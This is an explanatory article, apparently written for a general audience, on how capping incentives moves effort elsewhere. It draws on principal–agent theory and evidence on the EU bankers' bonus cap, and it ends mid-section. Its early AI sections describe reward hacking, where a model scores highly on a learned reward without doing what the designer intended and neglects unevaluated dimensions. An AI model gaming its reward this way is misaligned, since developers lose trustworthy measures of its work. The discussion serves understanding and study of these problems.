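# How capping incentives moves optimization pressure: lessons from pay regulation for AI

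## What is an incentive cap, and why might it move effort instead of reducing it?

An incentive cap is a rule that limits how much an agent can gain from a given action, result or form of pay. Governments have capped bankers' bonuses and executives' pay, firms cap sales commissions, and AI developers can cap the reward a model receives in training. The usual aim is to weaken an incentive that has grown too strong. A trader who can make several years' salary in one good year, and who loses little in a bad one, has reason to take risks that the bank's creditors would refuse. Capping the gain weakens that reason. But the trader still has time, skill and a wish to earn, and can still earn in ways the cap doesn't cover. A cap may therefore reduce effort, shift it to uncapped activities, or do some of both.

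Economists study such rules in terms of a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf. In the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on contract theory, the standard pair is an employer and an employee. Their interests differ, and the employer cannot watch everything the employee does, so the employer pays for something measurable. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants, such as test scores for education or quarterly revenue for the health of a firm. Optimization pressure is the push, from a person's choices or from a training process, towards whatever scores or pays more. It acts on the proxy, and it serves the principal only to the extent that improving the proxy also advances the principal's real aim.

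Relocation is a rise in effort or pay on an uncapped dimension, caused by a cap on another dimension. The leakage rate is the share of the reduction on the capped dimension that reappears on an uncapped one. It is zero if none of the reduction reappears and one if all of it does, in which case the cap has not reduced the total.

### Four kinds of cap

The simplest cap limits one component of pay, such as the annual bonus, but not salary, share grants or pension contributions. An employer who wants to keep someone's total pay the same can increase any of the uncapped components.

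A cap on a ratio limits one component relative to another. The EU bonus cap, for example, limits a banker's variable pay (bonuses and performance shares, which depend on results) to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with shareholder approval, so raising the salary also raises the ceiling. If an employee has a salary of 400,000 and a bonus of 1.2 million, the employer can comply with a 100% limit by paying 800,000 of each. The total is still 1.6 million, but the bonus has fallen by a third and the salary has doubled.

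When a cap covers total pay, relabelling bonus as salary doesn't get around it. People can still seek rewards the cap doesn't count, such as perks, income from outside work, or pay from an employer the rule doesn't cover.

A tax penalty above a threshold makes pay beyond that threshold more expensive but doesn't forbid it. Under the US limit on tax deductions for executive pay, for example, a company can still pay more if it decides the extra pay is worth the added cost.

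### Reward in AI training

In AI training, the developer corresponds to the employer and the model to the employee. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats specifying a reward for an AI system as closely related to the principal–agent problem, because in both, pressure on a measurable proxy can pull behaviour away from the aim behind it.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual procedure for training language models, the systems behind chatbots, on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer and express that preference as a score. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The language model's policy is its rule for choosing outputs, which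 gives a probability for every possible answer to a given prompt. Lambert calls the score a proxy at best, and too much optimization against it does damage. Getting a high score from a proxy without doing what the designer wanted is called reward hacking.

Developers commonly guard against this with a reference policy, a saved earlier version of the model from which the new one is not to stray far. They measure the distance with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

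KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π is the current policy and π_ref is the reference. If the two agree on every answer, the divergence is zero. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers a chance of 50% each, and training shifts this to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 in natural logarithms. It grows fastest when the new policy often gives answers that the reference policy would rarely give. Training multiplies the divergence by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that this is done because a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. A larger β holds the model closer to where it started. A capped reward limits the score but doesn't penalize distance from the old behaviour.

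### Why effort moves: the multitask model

The standard account of how incentives move effort between tasks is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). The theory of the time assumed an agent with one task and implied that employers should tie pay to results wherever they could measure results reasonably well, but real employers mostly pay fixed wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that real jobs have several parts, some of them hard to measure, so incentive pay both makes people work harder and directs their attention among their duties.

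In the model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a personal cost that depends on the whole combination. The principal gets the benefit, sees noisy measures of some of the tasks, and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on each measure. The agent raises effort on a task until the cost of a little more equals the commission on it. How the agent responds to a change in one commission therefore depends on how the tasks interact in the agent's costs. Two tasks are substitutes if work on one raises the cost of work on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. Most tasks are substitutes, if only because the agent's time is limited. (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), a paper on combining the outputs of AI models, uses the same distinction to describe dependencies between dimensions of output.)

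Their leading example was a live dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills. They miss curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write. If the tests measured basic skills perfectly and the rest not at all, the best commission on basic skills would be

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ the amount by which the unmeasured task's own marginal cost rises with effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ gives the effort the teacher withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit on the measured one. So the right commission is what the measured task is worth, less the value of what it crowds out. If the second term is larger, the principal should pay nothing for measured performance,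 or even penalise it, although the measure is perfect and the task worth doing.

In a second, more extreme case, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing. The builder can shift attention freely between punctuality and care. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then draws all of the builder's attention to punctuality, so the best contract is a fixed price. This holds even for a builder who does not mind risk. But it assumes that people will do some work without any incentive because, up to a point, they like working. A fixed price would not work for an agent who would do nothing without an incentive.

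Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by cutting the reward for whatever competes with it. When nobody can measure the task, only the second option is left. On this view, the purpose of a cap is to move effort from the capped task to the one that can't be measured.

### A worked example

A small case with numbers shows how much effort moves. An agent divides effort between two tasks, a and b, at a cost of

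a²/2 + b²/2 + γab

which is a cost function that Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Bonus Culture*, use for a similar problem. The number γ (gamma) measures how strongly the tasks get in each other's way. Let γ be 0.5, and let the agent earn 1 per unit of a and 0.6 per unit of b.

The marginal cost of a is a + γb, and the marginal cost of b is b + γa. The agent sets the first equal to 1 and the second equal to 0.6. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.93 and b = 0.13. Task a pays better, and effort on it displaces most of the effort the agent would otherwise put into b.

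Now let pay for a stop at a = 0.5. At that point a bit more a costs the agent about 0.68. That is less than the 1 it would earn just below the ceiling and more than the nothing it would earn above, so the agent goes up to the ceiling and stops. For b the rule has not changed. Its marginal cost must still equal 0.6, which means

b = 0.6 − γa

With a at 0.5, b rises to 0.35. Effort on a has fallen by 0.43, and effort on b has risen by half as much, 0.22. This happens because the equation holds with or without the cap, and each unit of effort removed from a adds γ units to b, so the leakage rate equals γ. Total effort has still dropped, from 1.07 to 0.85, so this cap has both reduced effort and moved it.

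| γ | a and b without the cap | a and b with the cap | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.93 and 0.13 | 0.50 and 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 (weak substitutes) | 0.92 and 0.42 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0 (independent) | 1.00 and 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.60 | 0 |
| −0.5 (complements) | 1.73 and 1.47 | 0.50 and 0.85 | −0.5 |

When γ is zero, the agent does as much b as before, so no effort moves there. The cap reduces both a and b when the tasks are complements.

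The agent moves effort to b only if b is worth enough to it. The 0.6 need not be money; it could reflect conscience or fear of a lawsuit. But if b brought in 0.25 or less per unit, the agent would do none of it even after the cap, and the cap would only reduce effort. The leakage rate also depends on whether it is measured in effort or pay. Half of the effort lost on a reappears on b, but only 30% of the pay does, since the agent loses 0.43 on a and gains 0.13 on b. Two researchers could therefore study the same workers, one counting hours and the other money, and correctly report different leakage rates.

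A cap on the agent's combined earnings from both tasks has a different effect in this example. Suppose it is set at half of what the agent earned before. The agent does best by halving both efforts, to 0.47 and 0.07. No effort moves from a to b, because earnings from b also count toward the cap. Effort could still move to something the cap doesn't cover.

Similar reasoning applies to AI training. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt the multitask model to AI systems. Their agent divides a limited budget of effort among many dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent works on covered dimensions both to raise its score and because of whatever it has absorbed of the designer's real aims. Only the second reason applies to uncovered dimensions. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered dimensions get too little effort,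 and they interpret this as a property of the situation that no patch to the reward will remove. The proof requires only that some dimension escapes evaluation and that the score has some influence on behaviour. The shortfall is smaller when dimensions are correlated, because work on a covered dimension can also improve an uncovered one.

In Wang and Huang's model, however, the agent has a fixed budget and always spends all of it. Capping one dimension therefore moves every unit of freed effort to another, a leakage rate of one. The worker in the example above could also do less. How closely a real training process resembles either case is an empirical question, and they left experiments to future work.

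### When relocation helps and when it harms

The arithmetic is the same whatever b is. Suppose b is quality that the agent had been neglecting, and each unit of it is worth 2 to the principal, while each unit of a is worth 1. The two parties' combined gain is the value of both tasks minus the agent's cost of effort. Pay cancels out because it only moves money from the principal to the agent. The combined gain is 0.69 without the cap and 0.93 with it, so weakening a strong incentive has made the two parties better off together. Holmstrom and Milgrom had this case in mind when they recommended weak incentives, and it is why a teacher on a fixed salary may teach better than one on commission.

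Suppose instead that b is manipulation, which raises the agent's pay and costs the principal 1 per unit, and that nothing else changes. The result is 0.29 without the cap and −0.12 with it. The cap turns a worthwhile arrangement into one that does net harm because it limits pay for honest work and leaves manipulation as the agent's best remaining source of income. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students the answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating. A limit on what that teacher could earn from the rating, by whatever route, might have helped, but a limit only on what the teacher could earn by teaching would hardly have done so. Their model does allow for manipulation, and the remedy is again a weaker incentive, but on the measure that the agent can manipulate.

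So the case for weak incentives supports a cap only when the principal wants more of some uncapped dimension and the agent has some motive to supply it. If the easiest alternative is to cheat, the same leakage rate is a reason against the cap.

### Employers respond too

In the example, only the cap changed in the contract, and the agent responded by changing behaviour. In practice, the employer can also respond by rewriting the contract, and either response can occur without the other. The employer who replaced a bonus of 1.2 million with equal parts salary and bonus moved a good deal of pay, but the new salary isn't tied to any task. The employee may therefore have less incentive to do whatever earned the bonus, without moving effort to anything else. Conversely, a worker can shift from honest sales to dubious ones while the contract stays the same.

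Competition for staff can explain why employers would resist a cap even if strong bonuses distort work inside their own firms, according to Bénabou and Tirole. In their model, workers have a measurable task, such as sales or trading profit, and an unmeasured one, such as care about risk or cooperation with colleagues, which they do from conscience or worry about liability. Some workers are more productive than others at the measurable task, but employers cannot tell which. Raising the fixed salary attracts everybody, while raising the bonus rate appeals most to people who expect to earn the bonus. Firms competing for the productive workers therefore push the bonus rate above the level that balances the two tasks. Each firm might prefer a lower rate, but if it lowered its rate alone, it would lose productive workers to its competitors.

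A cap can end this race. If regulators set it at the balanced rate, and firms have no other way of sorting workers, all firms offer the same contract and compete through fixed pay instead. In the model, this fully restores the efficient outcome, and tightening the cap down to that rate benefits both kinds of worker. Tightening it further does harm, because the measurable task is also worth doing.

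The result changes if firms can sort workers with another kind of reward. Bénabou and Tirole's examples are freedom to sit on other companies' boards, time for doctors to see private patients or for academics to consult, weak clawback terms that let people keep bonuses after things go wrong, and easy terms for quitting. A dollar spent on these rewards is worth less than a dollar to the person who gets them, but firms can still use them to sort workers if productive workers value them more than other workers do.

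A firm switches from salary to a perk when the switch saves more on other workers' pay than it wastes. Suppose a firm has ten workers, two of them highly productive, and a perk costs it $1 per worker. The perk is worth 80 cents to a productive worker and 40 cents to each of the others. If the firm gives the two productive workers the perk in place of 80 cents of salary, it wastes 20 cents on each, or 40 cents in all. Their contract also becomes 40 cents less attractive to each of the other eight, so the firm can pay those eight 40 cents less each without their trying to pass as productive. This saves $3.20, so the firm switches. If the perk were worth 50 cents to the productive workers and 45 cents to the others, the switch would waste $1 and save 40 cents, and the firm would keep paying salary.

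In the model, when switching from bonuses to perks is profitable for firms, any binding cap on bonuses makes the outcome worse, and a tighter cap does more harm. This is because the cap pushes firms to sort workers with perks, which is more wasteful than sorting them with bonuses. A cap on total earnings has the same problem if it doesn't count perks. A small tax on all earnings, however, always improves the outcome. It narrows the gap between what more and less productive workers would take home under the same contract, so the less productive gain less by passing for the others, and firms have less need to sort people with high bonus rates. A small tax also doesn't make switching to perks profitable. A 100% tax above a ceiling is equivalent to a cap, and does harm where perks are a good substitute. Bénabou and Tirole note that if perks become more wasteful as a firm hands out more of them,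 the two cases are no longer distinct, and a moderate cap could help where a severe one would not.

All of these verdicts are based only on the combined gains of workers and employers. Leaving out everyone else is a large omission for banks, because taxpayers pay if neglect of risk ends in a bailout, and so they benefit if a lower bonus rate shifts effort back towards caution. A cap that is wasteful for bankers and banks in Bénabou and Tirole's model could still be worth having for the public.

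## What did the EU bonus cap do to bankers' pay?

The European Union capped bankers' bonuses in 2013, after a financial crisis that regulators blamed partly on the way banks paid their staff. A 2016 European Commission staff paper traces the EU's rules on bankers' pay from a recommendation in April 2009, through binding rules that member states had to adopt by January 2011, to Directive 2013/36/EU, which introduced the cap. The earlier rules mostly covered how and when banks paid bonuses, requiring deferral (paying part of a bonus years later) and malus (cancelling that part if losses or misconduct come to light). The 2013 directive also limited the size of bonuses, with the stated aim of avoiding excessive risk-taking.

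The directive caps bonuses at 100% of fixed pay. Shareholders can raise the cap to 200% with a majority of 66% if at least half of the shares are represented at the vote, or 75% if not. Member states may set a lower limit. The cap covers material risk takers, the employees whose decisions can materially affect a bank's risk, such as senior managers and traders who can build up large positions. It has applied to pay for performance since 1 January 2014. EUbusiness reported that the EU adopted a common method for deciding who counts as a material risk taker. The new method roughly tripled the number of material risk takers at large UK banks between 2013 and 2014.

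The directive also lets member states allow a discount for long-deferred pay. A bank may count up to a quarter of a banker's variable pay at less than face value if it pays that part in shares or similar instruments and defers it for at least five years. Suppose a banker has fixed pay of 100 and a bonus limit of 200% of that, and the discount halves the counted value of the long-deferred quarter. Each 100 of bonus then counts as 87.5, so the largest permitted bonus is about 229 instead of 200. The discount favours bonuses that the bank can cancel if a risk turns out badly.

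The directive does not limit fixed pay, so it does not limit total pay either. The British government challenged the cap at the EU's Court of Justice, partly because it argued that the EU has no power to set pay. In November 2014 the court's adviser, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, rejected the challenge, reasoning that a ratio does not fix the level of pay when salaries are free to rise. Britain then withdrew the case.

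### What economists expected

In *Regulating Banking Bonuses in the European Union* (2013), Kevin J. Murphy, an economist at the University of Southern California, predicted that banks would raise fixed pay, which would leave them more exposed in a downturn because they can't cut salaries as easily as bonuses. He also expected weaker incentives to create value, a loss of talented staff to employers outside the rules, and more bad risks. Murphy argued that the traditional package of a low salary and a large bonus penalizes failure, because a banker who does badly loses most of a normal year's pay. A higher salary and a smaller bonus would reduce that penalty.

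Suppose a banker earns 100 in fixed pay and 300 in bonus, for a total of 400. If the bank leaves fixed pay unchanged, a 200% cap reduces the total to 300 and a 100% cap reduces it to 200. To keep the total at 400, the bank must raise fixed pay to 400 divided by one plus the permitted ratio.

| | No cap | 200% cap | 100% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 100 | 133 | 200 |
| Bonus | 300 | 267 | 200 |
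| Total | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Deferred part, at 60% of the bonus | 180 | 160 | 120 |
| Pay in a year without a bonus | 100 | 133 | 200 |

The leakage rate is one in both capped cases, but fixed pay and bonuses aren't interchangeable. Under the 100% cap, with 60% of the bonus deferred, the amount the bank can later cancel falls from 180 to 120. The banker's pay in a year without a bonus also doubles, which is Murphy's point about penalties.

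Average pay can also rise even if total pay in good years stays the same. If the banker gets no bonus one year in four, average pay is 325 without the cap and 350 with the 100% cap, because the bank pays the higher salary in the bad year too. The bank could therefore pay somewhat less than 400 in good years and still leave the banker as well off, especially if the banker values a guaranteed salary.

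### Role-based allowances

After the cap came in, many banks also raised fixed pay by creating role-based allowances, which are payments attached to a person's job. The rules classed all pay as either fixed or variable, and an allowance that depended on the role and not on results could count as fixed. Each euro of such an allowance raised the maximum bonus by one euro, or by two if shareholders had approved the higher limit. Allowances also had advantages over salaries for banks, which could change them when an employee moved jobs and leave them out of pension calculations.

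Some of these allowances were fixed mostly in name. In October 2014 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks, issued an opinion against them. It concluded that an allowance should count as variable pay if the bank had not set it in advance, if staff could not see how it was determined, if it was not permanent, or if it encouraged risk-taking. The EBA told national supervisors to make banks comply by the end of the year.

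The EBA turned this into a general test in guidelines published in December 2015 and applied from 2017. To count as fixed, pay must follow criteria set in advance and reflect experience and seniority, and the employee must be able to see the amount. The bank must maintain it for as long as the person holds the same role and responsibilities. The bank may not tie it to performance, or reduce, suspend or cancel it at its own discretion.

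These criteria ruled out the most obvious way to disguise a bonus as fixed pay. Banks could still pay allowances that met the criteria, and these are harder to cut in a bad year than the ones the EBA had objected to. Stricter enforcement of the line between fixed and variable pay may therefore have made banks' costs more rigid, a problem critics of the cap had warned about.

### What happened in six UK banks

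The most detailed evidence on how pay changed in the years after the cap's introduction comes from *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (2022), by the Bank of England researchers Sakalauskaite and Harris. They used confidential returns that six major UK banks made to their regulator from 2014 to 2019. Most earlier research had looked only at top executives, but these returns covered all material risk takers, between 4,400 and 4,900 people a year, and separated salaries, allowances, bonuses and the deferred part of bonuses. The returns did not include names, so Sakalauskaite and Harris followed individuals by matching job titles, departments and locations from year to year. They could follow about 60% of the sample for at least three years.

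There was little sign that the 100% limit mattered. Most of the banks used the 200% limit, and about a third of the people in the sample had bonuses larger than their fixed pay. Pay did not grow consistently faster or slower the following year for people with bonuses between 75% and 100% of fixed pay than for colleagues further from the 100% limit.

The pattern was different for bonuses near 200% of fixed pay. The table shows average pay growth, before any statistical adjustment, in the year after a banker's bonus reached a given share of fixed pay.

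| Bonus as a share of fixed pay | Bonus growth, next year | Fixed pay growth, next year | Total pay growth, next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–125% | −1.8% | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| 125–150% | −1.7% | 8.2% | 1.5% |
| 150–175% | −6.8% | 11.4% | 0.5% |
| 175–200% | −9.3% | 19.5% | 1.1% |

Fixed pay grew much faster for the group closest to the limit, while total pay grew at about the same rate as in the other groups. These raw figures could mislead, because someone with an exceptional bonus one year will often get a smaller one the next, with or without a cap. Sakalauskaite and Harris therefore compared bankers with ratios above 175% to colleagues at the same bank in the same year with ratios between 100% and 175%, and adjusted for each banker's earlier bonus size, ratio and pay growth.

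After these adjustments, fixed pay still grew about 5% more for the bankers near the limit, and their ratio of bonus to fixed pay grew about 12 percentage points less. Their bonuses grew nearly 4% less, but this difference was not statistically significant once Sakalauskaite and Harris allowed for bonus growth in the previous year. Total pay growth did not slow significantly either. Most of the extra fixed pay came through role-based allowances, which grew 8% more than the comparison group's, while salaries did not grow significantly more. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner had already found that when the cap was introduced, banks raised top executives' fixed pay to offset it.

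Promotions are a less likely explanation for the increase, although people who earn very large bonuses are more likely to be promoted. The returns did not record promotions, but a promotion would normally raise both salary and total pay, and neither rose significantly for the bankers near the limit. The increase was also concentrated in allowances, which fits a response to the cap better.

Bankers above 175% had an average bonus of about £814,000 and average fixed pay of about £499,000. For them, the estimated 4% reduction in bonus growth is about £33,000 and the estimated 5% increase in fixed pay growth is about £25,000, so roughly three-quarters of the bonus reduction leaked into fixed pay. The bonus estimate is too imprecise to put much weight on that number, and the data are compatible with full replacement. "No significant slowdown" in total pay means that the study could not detect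 one, so a small fall may still have occurred.

Only about 4% of the sample was in the group above 175%, with a peak of 5.5% in 2016. Sakalauskaite and Harris concluded that the yearly addition to banks' fixed costs was probably quite limited, which gives only modest support to Murphy's worry about rigid costs. However, the 4% may understate how many people the cap affected, because the data start in 2014, when the cap was already in force. Banks may have moved many bankers well below the limit by raising their fixed pay at the outset, and those people would appear in the comparison group. The study measures only the continuing adjustment for people who came close to the limit later.

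The shift to fixed pay matters more for the bankers concerned than for the banks' total costs. Banks pay it in cash and can't cancel it when a loan goes bad five years later. Sakalauskaite and Harris noted in a summary for a Bank of England staff blog that their analysis does not establish whether such drawbacks outweigh the benefits of the rules.

The same researchers also found signs of relocation under a rule that was not a cap. In 2016 UK regulators lengthened the minimum deferral period for some senior bankers from three years to five or seven, and left it at three for the rest. Total pay then rose more for the bankers who had to wait longer, as one would expect if banks compensated them for the delay and the added risk. Some of them also took on new legal responsibilities that year, but pay rose for those who did not as well. Seniority is harder to rule out as a cause, because the bankers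 with longer deferrals were generally more senior.

Before the reform, some banks deferred a larger part of bonuses than the rules required. For the affected bankers, this voluntary extra nearly halved in 2016. It had averaged only about 5% of bonuses in 2015, so the reduction did not undo the reform. But it worked against the rule, because banks deferred a smaller part of the bonus, though for longer.

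### High earners inside and outside the cap

The UK removed its cap in 2023, but the EU cap still applies to banks. Since 2021 it has not applied to most investment firms, a category that includes brokers, portfolio managers and firms that trade with their own money. The EBA's *High earners Dashboard* (2026) gives average ratios of variable to fixed pay for people who earned at least €1 million in a year.

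| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, under the cap | 85.4% | 87.8% | 98.5% |
| Investment firms, outside the cap | 459.1% | 304.8% | 358.7% |

At the 2024 ratios, about half of a high earner's pay was fixed in banks and a little over a fifth in investment firms. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the cap, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. The bank figures cover 2,266 people, including 586 executives on management bodies, 262 people in retail banking and 219 in corporate functions such as finance or personnel. The investment firms had only 288 high earners, and the largest group, 97 people, traded on the firm's own account or underwrote and placed securities. Such jobs may carry large bonuses wherever the law allows them. The ratio in investment firms also fell by about 150 percentage points and then rose by about 50 within two years, with no change in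 the cap, so profits and the mix of people matter a great deal.

Selection also pushes up the average ratio where pay is most variable. A trader with a low salary enters these figures only in a year when a large bonus takes the total past €1 million, while an executive with a high salary appears in good and poor years. The EBA's bank figures also include severance and sign-on payments that the cap leaves out, and some high earners who are not subject to the cap.

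A better test would track pay at the same investment firms before and after 2021 and compare the change with that in similar businesses inside banks, but the dashboard separates the two groups only from 2022. Its figures are consistent with the UK evidence that the cap holds down the ratio of bonuses to fixed pay, but they can't show how large the effect is or whether people under the cap earn less in total.

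### The Commission's second thoughts

The European Commission has become less confident about the pay rules over time. According to EU Reporter's *EU rules on remuneration for credit institutions and investment firms work* (2016), the Commission found that the rules had helped to curb excessive risk-taking. Its main reservations were about deferral and payment in shares at small banks or for staff with small bonuses. In a study for the Commission, the institute for financial services (2016) also described the maximum ratio as an effective incentive, "even at this early stage", and could not verify that regulated firms were at a disadvantage in attracting and keeping staff. That finding counts against Murphy's prediction about talent, but the evidence was very early. The European Commission (2016) called EBA reports a valuable source of data for its review, but those reports covered 2010 to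 2014, and the cap applied in only the last of those years.

Ten years later, the emphasis is on competition with other financial centres. The European Commission committed to "assess possible adjustments" to the pay rules for material risk takers in its policy paper of 17 July 2026, *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking*. It aims to reduce burden and complexity, limit unintended effects on pay structures, avoid distorting competition for specialised staff, and make the rules better suited to current systemic risks. The Commission does not propose to abolish the cap, and it says that pay should still not encourage excessive risk-taking.

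An accompanying European Commission staff paper is more critical. It lists several problems, including that the ratio is considered inflexible and "may have led to increased fixed remuneration", that it has made banks' costs less flexible, that some member states have added stricter rules, and that other major financial centres have no such limit. The first two complaints are close to what Murphy predicted in 2013. The paper draws on a consultation held from February to April 2026, in which most respondents thought the pay rules were too complex and poorly suited to current challenges, but it offers no new measurement of how much the cap raised fixed pay.

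The Commission took comments until 17 September and plans to publish legislative proposals in the first quarter of 2027, according to the European Commission's *Strengthening the EU banking sector* (2026). In November the campaign group WeMove Europe (2026) launched a petition against removing the cap. It described the new rules as a draft, but as of early December 2026 the Commission had not published a draft law, and the limits of 100% and 200% still applied.

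## Did the bonus cap make banks take less risk?

The cap changed how banks paid their staff, but the EU introduced it to make banks take less risk. The economic argument for it is that shareholders may want managers to gamble, and may use bonuses to get them to do it. Shareholders keep the profit when a gamble succeeds, but can lose only what they invested when it ruins the bank. Deposit insurance protects savers, and other lenders to a very large bank may expect the government to rescue it, so much of the loss falls on the insurance fund and on taxpayers.

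### The case for a cap

Hakenes and Schnabel modeled this argument in *Bank Bonuses and Bailouts* (2014). In the model, a bank's year can end well, moderately or in ruin, and the manager can make both extremes more likely without changing the average return. In an example from the working-paper version, *Bank Bonuses and Bail-outs* (2012), every 100 of assets turns into 140, 120 or nothing. Each outcome has a one-in-three chance if the manager takes no extra risk. If the manager gambles, the chances become about 51%, 12.5% and 36%, but the average stays at 87.

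Now suppose the bank owes insured depositors 90. The gamble raises shareholders' expected payoff by 2.7. Because it creates no value, that gain comes entirely from the deposit insurer, whose expected bill rises by the same amount.

Taking risks costs the manager something, such as the trouble of hiding them from supervisors, so shareholders have to pay for it. They pay a bonus z in the best outcome and nothing in the others, because a reward for a moderate year would encourage caution. The manager then chooses a level of risk

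a = z / [α × Y_h × (Y_h − Y_m)]

where Y_h and Y_m are the returns in the best and the moderate outcome, and α measures how costly risk-taking is for the manager. Risk is proportional to the bonus, so a cap that halves the bonus also halves the risk. Lenders who expect a rescue stop charging the bank more when it takes more risk, and shareholders respond by offering a larger bonus. A cap therefore does most good at the banks that governments are least willing to let fail.

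Bonuses can also reward useful work. Hakenes and Schnabel considered a manager who can raise the average return by working harder. A cap does harm in this case because the manager already works too little, since shareholders ignore the benefit that a safer bank brings to the deposit insurer. When the manager chooses both risk and effort, the same bonus encourages both, so a cap reduces both. They proved that some cap is always worthwhile if bailout expectations rise enough, but the loss of effort may matter more for a bank that is unlikely to be rescued.

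### How banks can respond to a cap

The manager in this model earns only the bonus, so a cap limits everything the manager can gain from a gamble. The EU rule limits only the ratio of bonus to fixed pay. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka point out this difference in *Does the bonus cap work?*, a 2023 review for the Bank of England's staff blog. They add that Hakenes and Schnabel do not let banks adjust the rest of the contract.

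Banks can respond by making bonuses harder to earn. Suppose a banker has fixed pay of 80 and a bonus limit of 100%, and cares only about average pay. A safe investment always returns 5%. A gamble has an equal chance of gaining or losing 15%, so its average return is zero. The table shows the average bonus the banker can expect from each.

| Bonus rule | Safe investment | Gamble | Banker's choice |
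|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per percentage point of profit, no cap | 50 | 75 | Gamble |
| The same, capped at 80 | 50 | 40 | Safe |
| 80 for a return of 10% or more, otherwise nothing | 0 | 40 | Gamble |

The cap works as intended if the bank keeps paying in proportion to profit, but it fails if the bank sets a target that only the gamble can reach, even though the bonus still can't exceed 80. The bank could also raise fixed pay to 150, which would allow the full bonus of 150 for a successful gamble and restore the result in the first row.

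Thanassoulis and Tanaka (2016) made the general version of this argument in *Optimising pay regulations to correct for too-big-to-fail*. Shareholders usually know roughly what range of results an executive can produce. They can concentrate the bonus within that range, so that pay rises steeply where the executive's choice matters and levels off only above it. Hakenes and Schnabel's model can't represent this response because it has only one rewarded outcome, which makes a smaller bonus the same as a less steep one.

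Higher salaries carry a risk because, as Murphy warned, banks can't cut them as easily as bonuses in a bad year. Thanassoulis (2012), in *The Case for Intervening in Bankers’ Pay*, therefore concluded that strict bonus caps would make banks more likely to fail. Suppose a bank has equity of 100 and a normal pay bill of 80, and loses 50 before paying anyone. If all pay is bonus, the bank can pay none and still have equity of 50. If half is salary, equity drops to 10, and if all is salary, the bank is insolvent. In an earlier version of the paper, Thanassoulis (2011) found pay bills larger than this, above 80% of shareholders' equity, in about 10% of cases in ten years of data on financial firms listed in New York. But those figures cover all employees, and the EU cap covers only material risk takers. Sakalauskaite and Harris, as described above, judged the yearly addition to UK banks' fixed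 costs to be quite limited.

Thanassoulis proposed a different kind of cap, a mild limit on a bank's total bonuses as a share of its assets. When banks compete for the same people, each bid raises what a rival has to pay and so makes the rival more fragile, a harm the bidder ignores. The limit would restrain the bidding while leaving most pay variable. In a later model, Thanassoulis (2017) estimated that a 20% cut in pay in 2009 would have protected the Swiss bank UBS as much as adding more than 1.5 percentage points to its ratio of Tier 1 capital, the core funds that absorb losses. Both proposals limit how much a bank spends on pay, which a cap on the ratio of bonus to salary does not.

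A secure salary may also make a cautious manager bolder, because a failed bet then takes away less of the manager's income. Koetter, in *Study on Europe's top bankers*, compares this to insurance. But a larger salary could also make managers more careful, since they lose more if the bank dismisses them after a failed bet. Which effect is stronger depends on how often banks dismiss managers for failed bets.

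### Evidence from European banks

The main study of the cap's introduction is *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023). It covers the executive directors of 45 large banks in 14 EU countries from 2010 to 2016. It compares executives whose 2013 contracts allowed a bonus above the new limit (the treated group) with executives whose contracts already complied (the control group). A 2019 draft with the same title, by Colonnello and colleagues, explains that they recorded the largest bonus each contract allowed, because bonuses actually paid also depend on how the year went.

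Banks lowered the maximum bonus for executives affected by the cap and raised their fixed pay, leaving expected total pay about the same. They did not change the performance measures behind the bonus or how strongly the bonus depended on them. Executives left more often on average after the cap, but the published study attributes this to chief executives at poorly performing banks. This does not fit well with the warning that the cap would drive away the best people.

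The published version finds no reduction in risk and calls its evidence "only suggestive". Earlier drafts reported firmer results that partly conflicted. In 2018, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner reported in *Effectiveness and (in)efficiencies of compensation regulation* that risks specific to individual banks had risen, while banks' shares had moved less closely with the market. The 2019 draft reported increases in both systematic risk, a bank's exposure to movements in the whole market, and systemic risk, its connection to a crisis of the whole financial system. The estimated effect on market exposure changed sign between drafts, so neither result deserves much weight.

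The comparison was difficult because banks that paid unusually large bonuses before 2014 differed from other banks in many ways, and the euro-area debt crisis and new capital rules affected them in the same years. Colonnello and colleagues adjusted for such events and also tried large US banks as a control group, but they could not rule out that executives affected by the cap had ended up at particular kinds of bank for reasons related to risk. Koetter has nonetheless called for the EU to abolish the cap because it can tempt cautious bankers into taking too much risk. The published finding supports the weaker claim that nobody has shown the cap to reduce risk at these banks.

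### Laboratory experiments

Data on whole banks can't show how a bonus rule changes one banker's choices, so researchers at the Bank of England and the London School of Economics ran two experiments in which people invested for an imaginary bank and earned real cash bonuses.

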